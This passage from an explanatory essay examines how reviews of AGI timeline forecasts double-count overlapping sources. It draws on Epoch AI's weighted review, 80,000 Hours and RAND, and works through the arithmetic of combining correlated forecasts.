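Researchers could use the platforms' price histories to estimate how much forecasters copy from other platforms. When one forecast jumps on a day without relevant news, they could measure how far the others move over the following days. If the others regularly follow, the effective number of sources is well below three. But forecasts that jump together on the day a company releases a new model are not evidence of copying, since everyone saw the same event.

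The 80% interval should not get narrower merely because a dashboard adds another platform. It describes uncertainty about the date, and much of that uncertainty is common to all the forecasters. The LEAP experts' median date of 2050 falls seven years after the dashboard's interval ends. They answered a different question, so the results don't contradict each other, but the interval summarises only the views of people who use three websites. According to 80,000 Hours, Metaculus forecasters seem unusually interested in AI, and the users who choose AGI questions on the other two sites may well be similar. Adding a fourth site with the same kind of users would do little to correct a bias they share.

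### Reviews that count a survey and its readers

Reviews of AI forecasts have the same difficulties, with the added problem that some forecasters have read the others' forecasts. Suppose a survey puts the chance of a milestone at 50%. A forecaster's own analysis gives 80%, and she averages it with the survey and publishes 65%. A reviewer who then averages the two published figures gets 57.5%, which gives the survey 75% of the weight and the forecaster's analysis 25%, even though her 65% already weighted them equally.

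Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, published a review that lists its weights. Its staff judged how likely each forecaster or group was to be well calibrated on this problem, and the review averaged their judgements. The figures date from 2022 and 2023, so they are out of date as forecasts but still useful as an example of weighting.

| Forecast | Weight | Median year | Connection with other forecasts in the review |
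|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2022 | 8% | 2059 | None stated |
| Metaculus | 23% | 2039 | Samotsvety chose members partly for their results here |
| Samotsvety, a team of eight forecasters | 40% | 2043 | See Metaculus; the team had also moved towards models of AI progress |
| Ajeya Cotra, a researcher | 17% | 2040 | Updates her own earlier model |
| Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk | 12% | 2060 | Draws on several models in the review |
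| Combined | 100% | 2045 | |

Metaculus and Samotsvety together have 63% of the weight. They are different groups, but they may share a habit that earns high scores on Metaculus. The survey has only 8% of the weight, but its real influence would be larger if the other forecasters took it into account.

The weights measure how much the staff trusted each source. They don't correct for overlap, because a copy of a trustworthy forecast is as trustworthy as the original. Suppose Samotsvety had published its work as two teams of four, and the staff had trusted each as much as they trusted the whole team. After rescaling, the two teams together would have had 57% of the weight instead of 40%. The combined chance by 2050 would have risen only from 57% to 58%, because Samotsvety's forecast was already close to the average. Duplicating a forecast further from the average would change the result more.

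The review also contains an extreme case of hidden weighting. It includes only the survey's answers to the task wording, which have a median of 2059, and gives zero weight to the occupation wording, which produced a date more than a century later. Epoch AI cautions that the forecasts define AGI or a similar milestone in different ways and that readers should therefore take extra care with the aggregates, but the review still omits the occupation answers.

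Epoch AI guards against one form of double counting better than most. It keeps explicit models separate from people's overall judgements because the judgements may already use the models as inputs. The models' combined median is 2089, 44 years later than the median for the judgements. Cotra's "biological anchors" receives half of the models' weight. It estimates when enough computing power will be affordable to train a system on a scale suggested by the human brain or by evolution.

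Averaging the two results, 27% and 57% by 2050, gives 42%, but a third of that answer depends on one model, biological anchors. The model supplies a quarter of the total directly, and Cotra's personal forecast, which she derived from it with new inputs, supplies another 8.5%. That excludes whatever Karnofsky and Samotsvety took from the model. Cotra's new inputs add some information, so the overlap is large but not complete.

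80,000 Hours reviews forecasts from five groups: company leaders, published researchers, Metaculus forecasters, a panel of superforecasters from 2022, and Samotsvety. Its summary table, too, uses only the researcher survey's task wording, although its text discusses the occupation answers. The table describes Metaculus, the superforecasters and Samotsvety as using the same definition of AGI, but Epoch AI reports that Samotsvety forecast a system able to pass a demanding Turing test, in which the human competitor can consult experts. An analyst who groups forecasts by definition would therefore put Samotsvety in a different group depending on which review they consulted.

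The review puts "some weight on all the groups" and concludes that AGI before 2030 is a realistic possibility that many experts doubt. Such a loose conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact weights. Overlap between the groups would matter far more if the review had combined the five groups' forecasts into one date with a narrow range.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* relies more heavily on independence. It says that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and argues that "the consistency of this shift across independent methods strengthens the signal". It adds that all the methods have significant limitations.

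Forecasts made by different methods can change for the same reason. Survey respondents give dates directly, while a model calculates them from trends in hardware and spending, but one event can affect both. The researchers in the 2023 survey and the forecasters on Metaculus had all watched the launch of ChatGPT, and a modeller can respond to the same event by lowering an estimate of how much computing power is needed. If all three forecasts moved because of that launch, their agreement shows that people interpreted it similarly, and does not amount to three separate observations that AGI is closer.

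Someone who reads several reviews can count the same forecasts yet again. The RAND publication cites the 80,000 Hours review, and both report the survey's date of 2047 and the fall in the Metaculus forecast from 50 years away to five. Finding these figures in both makes it more likely that the reviewers copied them correctly, but adds no evidence about AI.

### When an overlapping source is worth adding

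Two forecasters who share some evidence may each know something the other doesn't, so sources shouldn't be thrown out just because they overlap. In the earlier example, two forecasts of 70% justified 84% if the evidence was separate and 70% if it was identical. If each forecaster has instead read two equally persuasive reports, one of which both have read, each report multiplies the odds by √(7/3), or about 1.53. There are three different reports, so the correct odds are 1.53³, or about 3.6 to 1, a probability of 78%.

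To reach that figure, one multiplies the two forecasters' odds and divides once by the strength of the evidence they share:

combined odds = (7/3 × 7/3) / 1.53 ≈ 3.6.

Averaging would give 70% and throw away each forecaster's private report. This argument for keeping overlapping sources holds when a source has some evidence of its own and the analyst can roughly identify the common part. Company leaders are a plausible example, since they read the same public research as everyone else but also see systems before release. They also have commercial reasons to be optimistic, and an analyst has to allow for that bias.

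The best weights depend on how accurate each forecast is, as well as on how much the forecasts overlap. Suppose two forecasts of a date have typical errors of 10 and 15 years, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The best weight for the weaker forecast is then one seventh, which reduces the typical error from 10 years to 9.8. Equal weights would raise it to 10.9, so the analyst would do better to ignore the weaker forecast than to weight the two equally.

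With a correlation of 0.8, any positive weight on the weaker forecast makes the result worse. A positive weight can help only when the correlation is lower than the better forecast's typical error divided by the weaker one's, which here is 10/15, or 0.67. A negative weight could help in theory, but it is safe to use only if the analyst knows the correlation very accurately.

An overlapping source can also be valuable because its forecast differs. If the errors of the two wordings had a correlation of 0.8, the occupation answers would improve the precision of an average only about a tenth as much as an independent source would. But comparing the two sets of answers shows that changing the questionnaire could move the date by 69 years.
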